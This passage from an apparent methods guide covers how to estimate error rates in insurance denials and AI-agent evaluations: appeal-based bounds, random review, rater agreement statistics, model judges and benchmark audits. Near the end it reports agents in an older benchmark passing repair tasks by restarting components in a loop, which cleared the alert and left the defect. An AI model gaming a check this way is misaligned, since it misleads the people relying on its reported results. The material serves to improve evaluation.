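Appeals are no better for comparing insurers. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan overturned 51.0 per cent of its appealed denials and Centene overturned 95.5 per cent, but this doesn't show that Kaiser's denials are sounder. Patients appealed only 1.6 per cent of Kaiser's denials, so on the same assumptions between 0.8 and 99.2 per cent of all its denials were wrong. Kaiser is also unusual in generally running its own hospitals, which might affect both what doctors request and how they respond to a refusal.

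KFF's figures for traditional Medicare, the part that the government runs itself, show how a ranking can change with the denominator. In 2022, patients or providers appealed 19.6 per cent of denials for non-emergency ambulance transport and won 26.3 per cent of those appeals. For certain medical equipment, they appealed only 1.5 per cent of denials but won 63.9 per cent of the appeals. Equipment decisions look worse as a share of appeals, but ambulance decisions look worse as a share of all denials, because Medicare overturned about 5 per cent of them and only 1 per cent of the equipment denials. Neither comparison shows which kind of denial was wrong more often.

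To answer a similar question, the HHS Office of Inspector General randomly selected 250 prior authorisation denials from all the denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Of these, 247 were eligible. Experts in Medicare's coverage rules examined the files and sent those that raised a medical question to a physician. If the physician thought the treatment was necessary or wanted a second opinion, three physicians discussed the case and had to reach a consensus. A coverage expert then checked the remaining rules.

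The reviewers estimated that 13.3 per cent of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules (95 per cent confidence interval, 8.9 to 19.3 per cent), or about 1,631 of the 12,273 eligible denials that week. The insurers had reversed about 343 of those 1,631 within three months. They reversed every denial in the sample that met the rules and was appealed, but an auditor who relied on reversals to find wrong denials would have missed about four in five.

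The office also sampled refusals to pay for treatment already given. Of these, 18.1 per cent met the coverage and billing rules, and the insurers had reversed about a third of those within three months. Wrong payment refusals seem to have been discovered more often than wrong prior authorisation denials, perhaps because a provider with an unpaid bill has a strong reason to dispute the refusal, though the samples were small. If the true ratio differs this much between types of case, an insurer can't measure it once and use it to scale up every count of successful appeals.

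The two sources don't fully agree. For 2019, KFF reports that patients appealed 7.5 per cent of prior authorisation denials and won more than eight in ten of those appeals, so insurers overturned at least 6 per cent of all denials. The inspector general estimates that only 2.8 per cent of denials met the coverage rules and were reversed. Some of the gap may come from reversals after three months, from insurers outside the sample or from chance. But some of it probably comes from denials that insurers overturned after receiving new documents, which the inspector general would not have counted as wrong on the original file.

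The 13.3 per cent estimate relies on files that the insurers supplied, and the reviewers could not verify that the files were complete. The three-physician panel always examined a case if the first physician found the treatment necessary, but if the first physician found it unnecessary, the office usually accepted the denial without a panel. The panel was therefore more likely to catch the first physician's mistakes when they favoured the patient than when they favoured the insurer, so the estimate may be somewhat low. Medicare officials also told the office that insurers may add clinical criteria that don't contradict Medicare's rules, so those officials might have considered some of these denials allowable.

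### Reviewing approvals and denials at random

Random review does not depend on who complains, and it can uncover faults that nobody has reported. One insurer in the HHS Office of Inspector General's sample had refused to pay $108 for physical therapy because its software picked the wrong taxpayer number for the provider. The insurer found the fault only when the office asked for the file, and then reported that it might have affected 163 other payment requests.

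The review should cover approvals as well as denials. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), for example, examined 150 recorded runs of AI agents that operate a computer, all of which five benchmarks had scored as failures. The researchers asked whether each agent had really failed, the scoring had rejected a success, the task was broken, or the evidence was insufficient. They could estimate how many recorded failures were really successes, but not how many recorded successes were really failures, because their sample included no recorded successes.

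For the same reason, a travel insurer that reviews only denials can't find out how much it pays on invalid claims. It also can't calculate how likely it is to deny a valid claim. It would have to divide the 197 wrong denials by the number of valid claims among all 10,000, most of which the AI step did not deny.

The US Department of Labor has a long-running programme of this kind for unemployment insurance, called Benefit Accuracy Measurement. States draw random samples of payments and denials every week. Investigators then re-examine each sampled case and may contact the claimant or former employers for facts missing from the original file. States sample denials separately by reason, such as too little past income or the way the person left a job. An insurer could likewise sample its approvals, denials and referrals separately, as long as it weights the samples when it combines them.

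This approach assumes that the insurer samples from a complete list, that nobody can swap an awkward case for an easier one, and that the reviewer can still establish the truth. If some sampled cases have no verdict, the estimate becomes a range, as it does with undecidable cases. For example, if the senior handler finds 26 wrong denials among the 200 but the files for 20 others have disappeared, the estimate for all 1,000 is between 19.7 and 28.7 per cent, before accounting for sampling error.

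Reviewing a random sample of decisions can't show what would have happened if a decision had gone the other way. For example, a handler who re-reads a rejected loan application still can't tell whether the applicant would have repaid.

### Randomised exceptions

When a decision prevents the outcome that would show whether it was right, an organisation can make exceptions at random. Suppose a lender would normally refuse 1,000 applicants a month but lends to 50 of them, chosen at random. If 35 of the 50 repay, about 70 per cent of all 1,000 would probably have repaid, give or take 13 points. The estimate applies to the whole group because only chance determined which applicants got loans.

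The lender must choose the 50 exceptions by lot alone. If a loan officer can veto the ones that look riskiest, the 50 no longer represent the other refused applicants. Every refused applicant must also have some chance of selection, because the exceptions provide no direct evidence about a group that the lender never includes. Chen and colleagues call this second condition overlap.

The exceptions cost money when borrowers default, and in some settings they are indefensible. A court can't release dangerous defendants at random to find out whether they reoffend, and a hospital shouldn't withhold a needed scan to see what happens. Exceptions are easier to justify when they favour the person concerned and a mistake would do little harm. Chen and colleagues mention research on systems that learn this way, in which the decision-maker weighs the value of a new label against the loss from a worse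 decision.

The travel insurer could pick one in 50 of the claims that the AI step is about to deny and have a handler phone the airline or hospital first. This takes handler time, but the handler can check while the records are fresh and before the denial can influence anyone's behaviour. Paying randomly chosen denied claims instead would reveal little, since a traveller with an invalid claim will keep the money and say nothing.

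### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

Some organisations already have something close to a randomised experiment, because chance determines which employee handles a case and some employees are more lenient than others. Suppose a bank assigns applicants who look alike on paper to two loan officers at random, 100 to each:

| | Approved | Defaulted among those approved | Refused, outcome unknown | Possible defaults if all 100 had received loans |
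|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict officer | 70 | 4 | 30 | 4 to 34 |
| Lenient officer | 90 | 9 | 10 | 9 to 19 |

The last column uses the same worst-case bounds as the appeals. Because applicants were assigned to officers at random, both groups should have about the same true default rate, so the lenient officer's narrower range also applies to the strict officer's applicants. Without making any new loans, the bank has learned something about the people the strict officer refused.

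Lakkaraju and colleagues used this idea in 2017 to compare an algorithm's recommendations with bail judges' decisions. With their method, called contraction, the bank would take the 90 applicants whom the lenient officer approved and have a model refuse the 20 it rates riskiest, leaving 70 loans, as many as the strict officer made. If 3 of these borrowers defaulted, compared with 4 of the strict officer's, the model chose slightly better at the same approval rate, though a real test would need far more cases. The method assumes that the model would also have refused the 10 applicants whom the lenient officer turned down. Chen and colleagues report that this work found algorithms could outperform some judges in reducing reoffending, but they call contraction a heuristic.

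Chen and colleagues treat the assignment to an officer as an instrumental variable, something that shifts the decision but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Officers must differ in how often they approve, chance must determine which officer sees each applicant among those with the same recorded facts, and the officer must affect what the bank observes only through the decision. The comparison fails if the lenient officer also coaches borrowers on how to repay.

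Even these conditions usually narrow the default rate only to a range. Chen and colleagues get a single number by also assuming that, among applicants who look alike on paper, the hidden traits on which the officers disagree are unrelated to the risk of default. The default rate for all applicants then equals the difference in defaults divided by the difference in approvals, which at the bank is (9 − 4) / (90 − 70), or 25 per cent. But we already know from the lenient officer's records that the rate can't exceed 19 per cent, apart from sampling error. The extra assumption must therefore be false here, most likely because the officers agree about the safe applicants and disagree about the doubtful ones. Chen and colleagues consider the assumptions behind the single number too strong, and derive bounds to use when those assumptions fail.

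Liu and colleagues study what an auditor can conclude without making assumptions about the selection process. For one way of measuring accuracy and fairness, they give a test of whether any possible set of missing outcomes would make the current algorithm an efficient compromise between the two. If none would, they can construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. The work is a preliminary draft and has not yet been applied to real data, but it shows that an organisation can sometimes choose a better system without knowing how accurate either system is.

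A travel insurer with one AI step can't use differences in leniency directly, because the same system makes every decision. It could run a stricter and a more lenient version side by side and assign claims to them at random. This would in effect make randomised exceptions for the claims that the two versions decide differently, and the insurer would still need to make enquiries to find out which of those claims were valid.

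### Unknown records in tests of AI agents

Test results for AI agents can have the same gap, even though the test runs on a computer. A benchmark may report that an agent changed an order correctly while the stored files no longer show the order's final state. In *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?*, Gao and Zhou (2026) review completed runs and label each one Evidence Pass if the stored files support the benchmark's claim, Evidence Fail if they contradict it, and Unknown if they are insufficient. With P passes and U unknowns among N records, they report the score as a range from P/N to (P + U)/N. This is the formula from the appeals example, applied to successes instead of wrong denials.

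The range can be much narrower than the one from appeals. Junjie Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, reports that Gao and Zhou audited 300 runs in the retail part of τ³-bench, a successor to τ²-bench, and found only one with missing evidence of the final state. That run adds a third of a percentage point to the range. They also found that the benchmark's score disagreed with the recorded actions in 24 runs (8 per cent), so a benchmark's verdicts can be doubtful even when it stores nearly all the evidence an auditor needs.

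Counting unknown records as failures can be more misleading. *AgentEval* (2026) describes an experiment with 192 runs of agents handling returns for a simulated shop. With complete records, two independent checks agreed that the agent had handled the return correctly in 187 runs and incorrectly in 5, a success rate of 97.4 per cent. The researchers then removed required fields from copies of the records, without changing what the agents had done. A simple checker marked all 192 copies as failures, which would give a success rate of zero. A checker that first tested whether the record was complete marked all 192 as unknown, so the success rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. That range is too wide to measure the agents' performance, but it includes the true rate, and an auditor who sees it knows to recover the missing fields before reporting a score.

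## Human experts as the oracle

The estimate that 13 per cent of the unappealed denials were wrong depends on one senior handler, who read 200 files and marked 26 denials as wrong. Another handler might have marked 15 or 40. Before the insurer uses people as its oracle, it needs to find out how much their verdicts vary from person to person.

### How much experts differ

An organisation can measure disagreement among its experts without knowing the right answers. *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016) defines noise as chance variation in judgement and describes a "noise audit", in which several professionals assess the same cases separately. If one values a case at $600 and another at $1,000, the $400 difference is 50 per cent of their average. The noise index for a case is the average of this percentage over all pairs of professionals.

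They ran such audits at two financial firms, with about 70 professionals in one and 50 in the other. Managers wrote realistic case files, and the professionals all spent about half of the same day on two to four of them, without knowing that the study was about consistency. Executives had expected differences of 5 to 10 per cent, but the average noise index was 48 per cent in one firm and 60 per cent in the other. Among people with at least five years in the job, it was 46 and 62 per cent, so experience hardly helped.

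strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021), a review of Kahneman's later book with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, gives figures from an audit at an insurance company. The median difference was 55 per cent between underwriters' prices for identical policies and 43 per cent between claims adjusters' payouts for identical claims. Unusual cases probably don't explain such gaps. In an interview excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman says that the insurance company he worked with had constructed "very routine, standard cases".

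These figures describe amounts of money. Two adjusters can agree that a claim is valid and still pay different sums, so the travel insurer can't infer from a 43 per cent difference in payouts how often two of its handlers would disagree about a denial, and has to measure that itself.

In their book, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein separate three sources of variation. One handler may be stricter than the others overall (level noise), or strict about luggage but lenient about illness (pattern noise). The same handler may also judge a file differently on another day (occasion noise). Kahneman and colleagues report that when pathologists assessed the same biopsies twice, their two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.61. The insurer can check for occasion noise by putting 20 of a handler's earlier files back in the pile a month later.

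### Choosing reviewers and writing the rubric

Long-serving handlers aren't necessarily consistent, so the insurer should test its candidates. It could give them 20 old claims that the policy's wording settles, such as claims for trips that began after the cover had ended, and keep those who decide them correctly. It should exclude anyone who wrote the AI step's instructions.

The reviewers then need a rubric, a list of questions they answer about every file. For a baggage denial, the questions might include which clause the denial relies on, who had custody of the bag, whether the AI step failed to request a document it was required to, and which actions a competent handler could defend. Reviewers give their overall verdict after answering these questions.

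A single overall question would be quicker, but an expert's overall judgement may not match the same expert's view of the details. RAND's *Appropriateness of Care* compared two ways of judging when endarterectomy, an operation to clear a narrowed artery, is appropriate. Eight physicians judged the operation's appropriateness directly for 45 types of case. They also estimated the chances of outcomes such as a stroke with and without the operation, and the researchers used those estimates to calculate how appropriate it would be. The two rankings had a significant positive correlation for only two physicians. This doesn't show which ranking was wrong, and some physicians may have been better at judging the whole case than at estimating probabilities. But if a handler writes that the airline had the bag and then marks the denial as correct, someone should ask the handler to explain before anyone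 compares labels.

The handlers should pilot the rubric by separately labelling about 30 claims from outside the sample, then discussing every disagreement. If two handlers disagree because one overlooked a receipt, the rubric may need a reminder to open every attachment. If they disagree about whether a bag under a café chair is "unattended", the insurer has to amend its definition or accept both answers. The handlers then test the revised rubric on new claims, since they already know each other's views on the old ones, and the insurer commits to the final version in the evaluation plan.

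Revising a rubric until everyone agrees can also change what it measures. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, the labels agreed only after the researchers narrowed the criterion. For example, handlers would agree almost perfectly on whether the AI step sent a denial letter, but the insurer wants to know whether it should have sent one.

### What the reviewers should see

Reviewers should not see what happened after the decision. Outcomes affected the students' ratings in Baron and Hershey's experiments, and they affect experienced professionals' ratings too. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases that had gone badly. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. According to a US government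 summary of the study, the anaesthetists were about 30 per cent more likely to judge the care substandard when the injury was severe. The care was identical, so the difference must have come from knowing about the injury.

Knowing the outcome can even affect what experts see in an image. Radiologists who know how a patient fared read chest X-rays differently from those who don't, according to AHRQ PSNet, the patient safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. PSNet recommends hiding the outcome and having an independent panel assess the process of care.

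The insurer should remove appeals and later payments from the files. It should also mix approvals and referrals in with the denials and hide the AI step's decision, because reviewers who see that decision may be influenced by it.

But reviewers can also see too little. *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023) draws on 11 months of observing managers at a leading health care organisation as they tested five AI tools. The developers had promised impressive performance, but several of the tools did extremely poorly in the organisation's own pilots.

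One tool classified mammograms as "likely cancer" or "likely benign" and had outperformed every expert in its developers' test. The managers found that the reference labels came from a panel of radiologists who had judged each case from a single mammogram, the same image the tool received. The developers called this an apples-to-apples comparison. The managers considered such labels dangerous because the profession checks these diagnoses against biopsies and patients' later health. Where a biopsy isn't possible, doctors compare several images over time, examine the patient and consider risk factors. The test showed that the tool was good at matching what radiologists concluded from one image, but it didn't measure how well the tool detected cancer. The managers decided to build a new tool with their own data scientists, using better labels.

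Lebovitz and colleagues studied one organisation and don't report how the mammogram tool would have scored against biopsies. Their example is consistent with the advice to hide later information, because the radiologists and the claims handlers are answering different questions. Whether a patient has cancer is a fact about the patient, and a later biopsy is good evidence of it. Whether the AI step should have denied a claim depends on the information it had or should have obtained, so the handlers need both what it read and any document it was required to request. If they saw only what the AI step read, they could miss the baggage receipt too and confirm the suitcase denial.

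### Measuring agreement

Each handler should label the files alone, in a different random order, and submit the labels before discussing any of them. The insurer can then measure how often the handlers agree.

Suppose two handlers review the same 200 denials. Both mark 160 as correct and 20 as wrong. They disagree on the other 20, with each handler marking 10 of them as wrong. They agree on 180 of the 200, or 90 per cent. But both mark most denials as correct, so they would often agree even if they assigned their labels at random. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, adjusts for this:

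κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each handler kept the same totals but assigned the labels at random. Each handler marked 170 of the 200 denials (85 per cent) as correct and 30 (15 per cent) as wrong. By chance, both would say "correct" in 0.85 × 0.85 of cases and "wrong" in 0.15 × 0.15, so pₑ is 0.745. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

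Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high. Take two handlers who each confirm 20 per cent of wrong denials and reject 5 per cent of correct ones, and assume that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely. Their skill stays the same in every row of this table, and only the share of wrong denials changes:

| Share of denials that are really wrong | Raw agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
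|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | 51% | 0.58 |
| 10% | 88% | 78% | 0.46 |
| 2% | 90% | 88% | 0.18 |

In the last row, 20 of every 1,000 denials are wrong. Each handler marks about 65 as wrong, 16 correctly and 49 incorrectly. Both handlers mark the same denial as wrong in only about 15 cases, but they agree on 90 per cent of the files because both confirm most of the correct denials. The low kappa is a good reason to distrust a single handler's verdict of "wrong" in this group, but it doesn't mean that these handlers are worse than those in the first row.

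So the insurer shouldn't require the same kappa for every type of claim, and a higher kappa among its luggage handlers doesn't show that they are more careful than its medical handlers. Kappa has to be read together with the share of wrong cases. For example, Omurtag and Fenton (2012) need both the kappa of a medical test's readers and the prevalence of the condition to work out the readers' accuracy in *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*. The insurer should report all four counts (both "correct", both "wrong" and the two kinds of disagreement) so that others can calculate the measures they need.

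Neither measure can detect a mistake that the handlers share. If the insurer's training manual misstates the exclusion for unattended baggage, two handlers who follow it will agree perfectly and both be wrong.

### Settling disagreements and keeping the labels

The evaluation needs a reference label for the 20 denials on which the handlers disagreed. Adjudication is a set procedure for settling disagreements between people who labelled the same case independently. A majority vote of three is simple, but two handlers who missed the receipt can outvote the one who found it. In a discussion, all three would learn of the receipt, but a junior handler may defer to a senior one because of rank. To get most of the benefit of both methods, the insurer can have each handler write down the clause and the facts behind the verdict, then pass these reasons without names to a third handler, who decides.

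The adjudicator should also record why the handlers disagreed. If a handler overlooked a document, the remedy is clear. If the policy's wording supports both verdicts, the reference label should allow both, because choosing one would hide the ambiguity.

If an adjudicator reviews only the cases on which experts disagree, the mistakes they share go uncorrected. The inspector general's review of Medicare Advantage denials had a related weakness, because it usually accepted a denial without a panel if the first physician found the treatment unnecessary. The travel insurer could mix the 20 disputed denials with a random 20 of the 180 on which its handlers agreed, and send them all to the adjudicator. If the adjudicator overturns several of the agreed labels, the handlers' agreement is weak evidence that a label is correct.

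The insurer should keep the handlers' original labels along with the final ones. After adjudication, each of the 200 denials has a single verdict, so they all look equally certain, even though the handlers disagreed about one in ten. The insurer can also use the original labels to estimate how often each handler is wrong.

### Estimating each reviewer's error rates

A majority vote gives careful and careless reviewers the same weight. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that treats the correct answer for each case as unknown and estimates each reviewer's false pass and false fail rates from the labels alone.

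The calculation usually starts from the majority vote. It compares each handler's labels with the majority's to get a first estimate of the handler's error rates. It then uses these rates to calculate the probability that each denial was wrong, giving more weight to handlers who seem to make fewer mistakes. These probabilities produce better estimates of the error rates, which produce better probabilities, and the calculation repeats until the numbers stop changing.

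For example, suppose the method estimates that 10 per cent of denials are wrong. Handler A confirms 10 per cent of wrong denials and rejects 2 per cent of correct ones, while handlers B and C each confirm 40 per cent of wrong denials and reject 10 per cent of correct ones. A marks a denial as wrong, and B and C mark it as correct. If the denial is wrong, the probability of these three labels is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.144. If it is correct, the probability is 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.016. The labels are therefore about nine times as likely if the denial is wrong, but correct denials are nine times as common as wrong ones. The probability that this denial was wrong is about 50 per cent, whereas a majority vote would have recorded it as correct.

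The method generally needs at least three handlers. Two handlers with two possible labels produce four combinations, whose shares must add up to 1, so the data provide only three independent numbers. But there are five unknowns: two error rates per handler and the share of wrong denials. Three handlers produce eight combinations and therefore seven independent numbers, which match the seven unknowns. The analyst also has to assume that the handlers are right more often than chance, because otherwise the same data would fit equally well with the meanings of the two labels swapped.

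The method also assumes that, among cases with the same correct answer, one reviewer's mistake makes another's no more likely. Handlers often break this assumption because some files are hard for everyone and colleagues learn from the same manual. If all three handlers misread the exclusion in the same way, their agreement will count as accuracy and the estimated error rates will be too low. Estimates of false pass rates can also be unstable because they depend on the few wrong denials, perhaps 26 in a sample of 200. The insurer can use the results to decide whom to retrain and which cases to review again, but it needs outside evidence to learn whether the handlers are right.

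### When more than one answer is reasonable

Dawid and Skene's method assumes that every case has one true label, but a handler may think that two verdicts on the same denial are both reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Unlike disagreement, it can occur with a single handler.

Evaluators usually use forced choice, where each person must pick one label. Suppose ten handlers review the denial of the bag under the café chair, and five label it "correct" and five "wrong". Perhaps five think the denial was plainly right and five think it was indefensible. Or perhaps all ten think either verdict is reasonable and picked one arbitrarily. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced-choice labels can't distinguish between such possibilities unless evaluators tell people what to do when several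 answers fit.

They propose asking each person for a response set, meaning every label that person considers reasonable. For each case, the evaluator records the share of people whose set includes each label. If 90 per cent of handlers would accept "correct" and 40 per cent would accept "wrong", the case gets the pair (0.9, 0.4). The shares needn't add up to 1 because a handler can accept both labels.

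This matters when an organisation chooses a model judge, a language model prompted to decide whether another system's output or action was correct. Evaluators usually choose the model that agrees most often with human labels. Suppose the insurer compares two models on 100 denials, of which 60 have one clear verdict and 40 could reasonably go either way. When forced to choose, its handlers mark all 40 open cases as "correct". Model A recognises exactly which verdicts are reasonable in all 100 cases, but when forced to choose, it marks the 40 open cases as "wrong". Model B marks them as "correct", as the handlers do, but misjudges 20 of the clear cases. On forced-choice labels, B scores higher, agreeing with the handlers on 80 cases to A's 60. With response sets, which record every verdict considered reasonable, A agrees with the handlers on all 100 cases and B on at most 80.

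Guerdan and colleagues tested this with nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks, such as judging whether a text is toxic or a summary is fluent. They scored each model by how well its decisions in later use, such as which texts to filter out, matched decisions based on people's response sets. Models chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31 per cent worse than models chosen with response sets. In an earlier version of the study with eight models, Mistral Small was the best judge of toxicity by response sets but ranked seventh by forced choice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by forced choice, but its decisions were 30 per cent less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were.

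The researchers simulated the human response sets in these experiments because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. They varied the probability that someone who had chosen the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. They took the range of values from the models, which they could ask for both forced choices and response sets. The losses therefore depend on people behaving within that range, and 31 per cent is the worst result rather than a typical one. When this probability was low, the best forced-choice measure, which compares the models' answers with the full spread of human labels, did almost as well as response sets.

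The simplest remedy is to add an option such as "either verdict is defensible", with clear instructions on when to use it. If the insurer already has thousands of forced-choice labels, it doesn't have to relabel every case. Guerdan and colleagues collected both kinds of answer on 100 cases, used them to estimate how people choose when forced, and got nearly the full benefit. Response sets take more thought, and handlers could use the extra option to avoid difficult decisions. Requiring them to name a clause or fact for each verdict they accept should discourage this.

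### What a panel adds for its cost

If each reading costs the insurer 20 euros in handler time, as a referral does, two independent readings of 200 files cost 8,000 euros, and adjudicating 40 of them adds 800. At 20 minutes a file, each handler needs about 67 hours, which could take a month or more alongside normal work. By then the insurer may have updated the AI step. The labels will still be useful if the handlers recorded which actions were acceptable for each file, because the insurer can run the new version on the same files and compare its decisions with those actions.

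Having several handlers review each denial reduces the effect of individual mistakes. If each handler confirms 20 per cent of wrong denials and rejects 5 per cent of correct ones, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three confirms about 10 per cent of wrong denials and rejects fewer than 1 per cent of correct ones. Shared mistakes limit the gain. If all three handlers misread the policy in the same way in 10 per cent of wrong denials, and each still confirms 20 per cent overall, the vote confirms about 13 per cent. Adding handlers with the same training would not bring that below 10 per cent, so the insurer might gain more from one reviewer trained elsewhere.

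The insurer also has to choose between more readings per file and more files. For 12,000 euros, it could have three handlers read the same 200 files or one handler read 600 different ones. If 13 per cent of denials were marked as wrong, the sampling error would be about 5 percentage points either way for 200 files and 3 points for 600. But the larger sample's results would include all of the single handler's mistakes, and the insurer would have no second reading to show how common they were. A reasonable compromise is to have one handler read most of the files and a second handler read a random share of them, large enough to show whether the two differ.

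A panel can't cover the whole workflow, because two readings of all 10,000 claims would cost 400,000 euros a month. But a few hundred carefully labelled cases can also show how often a cheaper oracle, such as a rule or a model judge, is wrong.

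## Automated checks and model judges as the oracle

Having even one handler read each of the 10,000 claims would cost the travel insurer 200,000 euros a month. A program can check every claim for a tiny fraction of that, but the insurer has to supply something first, and each kind of program misses certain mistakes.

### Executable rules

An executable rule is a condition that a program can test against the records. For example, if the AI step denies a claim because the cover had ended, the date of the loss must fall after the policy's end date. The program finds every denial on that ground, compares the two dates and returns a pass or a fail. This works only if the policy clause has one possible reading and the insurer's records store the relevant facts as separate fields.

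Suppose a traveller lost a bag on 3 April, the policy ended on 15 April, and the AI step denied the claim because it misread the date of the loss as 30 April. The rule will catch the mistake if it takes the date from the claim form or the airline's records, but will pass the denial if it takes the date from the AI step's own summary.

A rule could also catch the suitcase denial: "If a denial relies on the exclusion for unattended baggage, the file must not contain an airline's baggage receipt." But this rule would fail a correct denial if the receipt was for a different bag, and it would pass a wrong denial if the traveller had left the bag with a hotel porter who gave no receipt. Someone could add a rule for porters, but rules cover only the situations that somebody thought of.

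The insurer should therefore report how many denials its rules applied to. If they applied to 300 of the 1,000 denials and 12 of those broke a rule, the violation rate is 4 per cent for those 300, and the other 700 remain unchecked.

### Comparing the final state

A state check compares the insurer's database after a case with what it would contain after a correct decision. For a test claim, someone writes down the expected result: the status is "denied", the reason is expired cover, there is no payment, the traveller has one new letter, and no other customer's record has changed. A program then reports any difference, such as a note in the wrong customer's record.

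Someone has to work out the expected state for every case. For a live claim, that means deciding the claim by hand, so the method suits prepared test claims.

The check also doesn't cover how the AI step reached the result. If the AI step pays a claim without opening the receipts and the claim happens to be valid, the database will still be correct. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* cites research on the airline part of τ²-bench in which 8 to 17 per cent of the calls that changed data broke the policy in some way, even when the final state was right.

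*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example. It tests agents that repair failures in a live cloud computing system. The agent first states the cause of the failure and then tries to fix it, and a program checks whether the fault has gone and the service is healthy. When agents named the wrong cause, their repairs still succeeded in 22 to 62 per cent of runs, depending on the agent. Some agents corrected themselves along the way, but others applied a familiar remedy to a familiar symptom without understanding the failure.

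The result also depends on which part of the state the program checks. Clark and colleagues report that in ITBench, an older benchmark, an agent could "solve" 8 of 18 repair tasks by restarting components in a loop, which cleared the alert but left the defect in place. An insurer that checked only whether a claim's status was "closed" would pass a claim that the AI step had closed without deciding it.

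### A second implementation

Davis and Weyuker's pseudo-oracle is a second version of the program, written by a different team. It needs no list of expected answers. The insurer could have another team build a claims system from the policy alone, without seeing the AI step's instructions, and run both systems on the same files.

Suppose each system can only approve or deny, each gets 5 per cent of the 10,000 claims wrong, and their mistakes are independent. Both are then wrong on 25 claims, and they disagree on 950. A handler who reads those 950 files will find 475 of the AI step's 500 mistakes. This costs 19,000 euros, compared with 200,000 for reading all 10,000.

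The saving depends on the two systems making different mistakes, which is doubtful if both rely on similar language models. The insurer also has to pay for a second system that is nearly as good as the first, because a poor one would disagree too often.

### Changing the input on purpose

In 1998, T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed a way to test a program without knowing the right output for any single input. The tester runs the program on two related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be. For example, a sine function must give the same result for x and π − x. A metamorphic relation is a rule that a particular change to the input should leave the output unchanged or move it in a known direction.

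The insurer could test the AI step with relations like these:

| Change to a copy of the claim | What should happen to the decision |
|---|---|
| Replace the traveller's name in every document | It stays the same |
| Put the attachments in a different order | It stays the same |
| Add the airline's baggage receipt to the suitcase claim | A denial for unattended baggage becomes an approval or a referral |
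| Move the date of the loss from inside the period of cover to after it | An approval becomes a denial |
| Raise a valid claim from 400 to 4,000 euros, above the AI step's limit of 1,000 | An approval becomes a referral |

The insurer needs a copy of the AI step that it can run without paying anyone or sending letters. It also has to make each change consistently across the claim's documents. If it changes the name on the claim form but not on the boarding pass, the AI step may have a good reason to change its decision.

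A language model may also give different answers to the same claim, so the insurer needs a baseline. Suppose 10 decisions change when the insurer reruns 500 unchanged claims, and 35 change when it reruns them with the names replaced. About 25 of those 35 changes are probably due to the names.

A broken relation doesn't always mean that a decision was wrong. If the acceptable set for a claim is "deny or refer", changing the name might only switch the decision from one acceptable option to the other. Conversely, an AI step that denies every lost-luggage claim, including valid ones, satisfies the first two relations because its decision never depends on who sends the claim or the order of the papers.

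### How a model judge works

Unlike these checks, a model judge can at least try to decide from a traveller's letter whether a bag under a café chair was unattended.

*From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes such a judge by its inputs and outputs. The judge receives the item or items to evaluate, the criteria, and sometimes a reference, such as a known correct answer. It may score one item, compare two, or rank several. It returns a result and can add an explanation and suggestions for improvement.

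For a denial, the insurer would have the judge score one item at a time. The prompt would contain the definition of a correct decision, the policy, the file as it stood when the AI step decided, the list of documents the AI step had to request, and the denial itself. The judge would return "correct", "wrong", "either verdict is defensible" or "cannot tell", and cite the clause and document that support its answer. The insurer should also fix the model's version, how many times to run it on each case, and how to handle differing answers. These choices belong in the evaluation plan because changing any of them can change the results.

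Teams use model judges mainly because human evaluators are slow and expensive, but also because they get tired. He et al. cite a survey in which 84 per cent of software engineering researchers agreed that human evaluation is problematic, chiefly because of the time, specialist knowledge and money it takes. He et al. also found 42 studies that used model judges in software engineering: 1 from 2023, 15 from 2024, and 26 from 2025 up to August.

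The difference in cost is large. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, a small judge model with a policy document in its prompt assessed 2,160 conversations, twice each, for $5.10. At that price, judging 10,000 claims twice each would cost about $24, though claim files may be longer than those conversations and a stronger model would cost more.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which proposed using models to judge chatbots, found that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. But a model that can predict which of two chat answers people prefer may still be unable to tell whether an insurer owed a traveller money.

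### Four evaluators and 2,160 conversations

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Sungbin Im tested whether a judge can replace an answer key when an agent changes customers' records. Two agent models, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1, handled 50 airline tasks and 40 shop tasks from τ²-bench, with four settings for safeguards and three repetitions of each combination. This produced 2,160 episodes, each a conversation about one customer's request. Four evaluators then scored every episode:

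- Final-state scoring, the benchmark's own method, compared the database and the required actions with an answer key.
- A model judge, GPT-4.1 mini, read the conversation and the log of the agent's actions, without the answer key or the company's policy.
- The same judge did this again with the full policy in its prompt.
- A rule compared two facts: whether the task called for any change to the database, and whether the agent made one. If only one of them was true, the episode failed.

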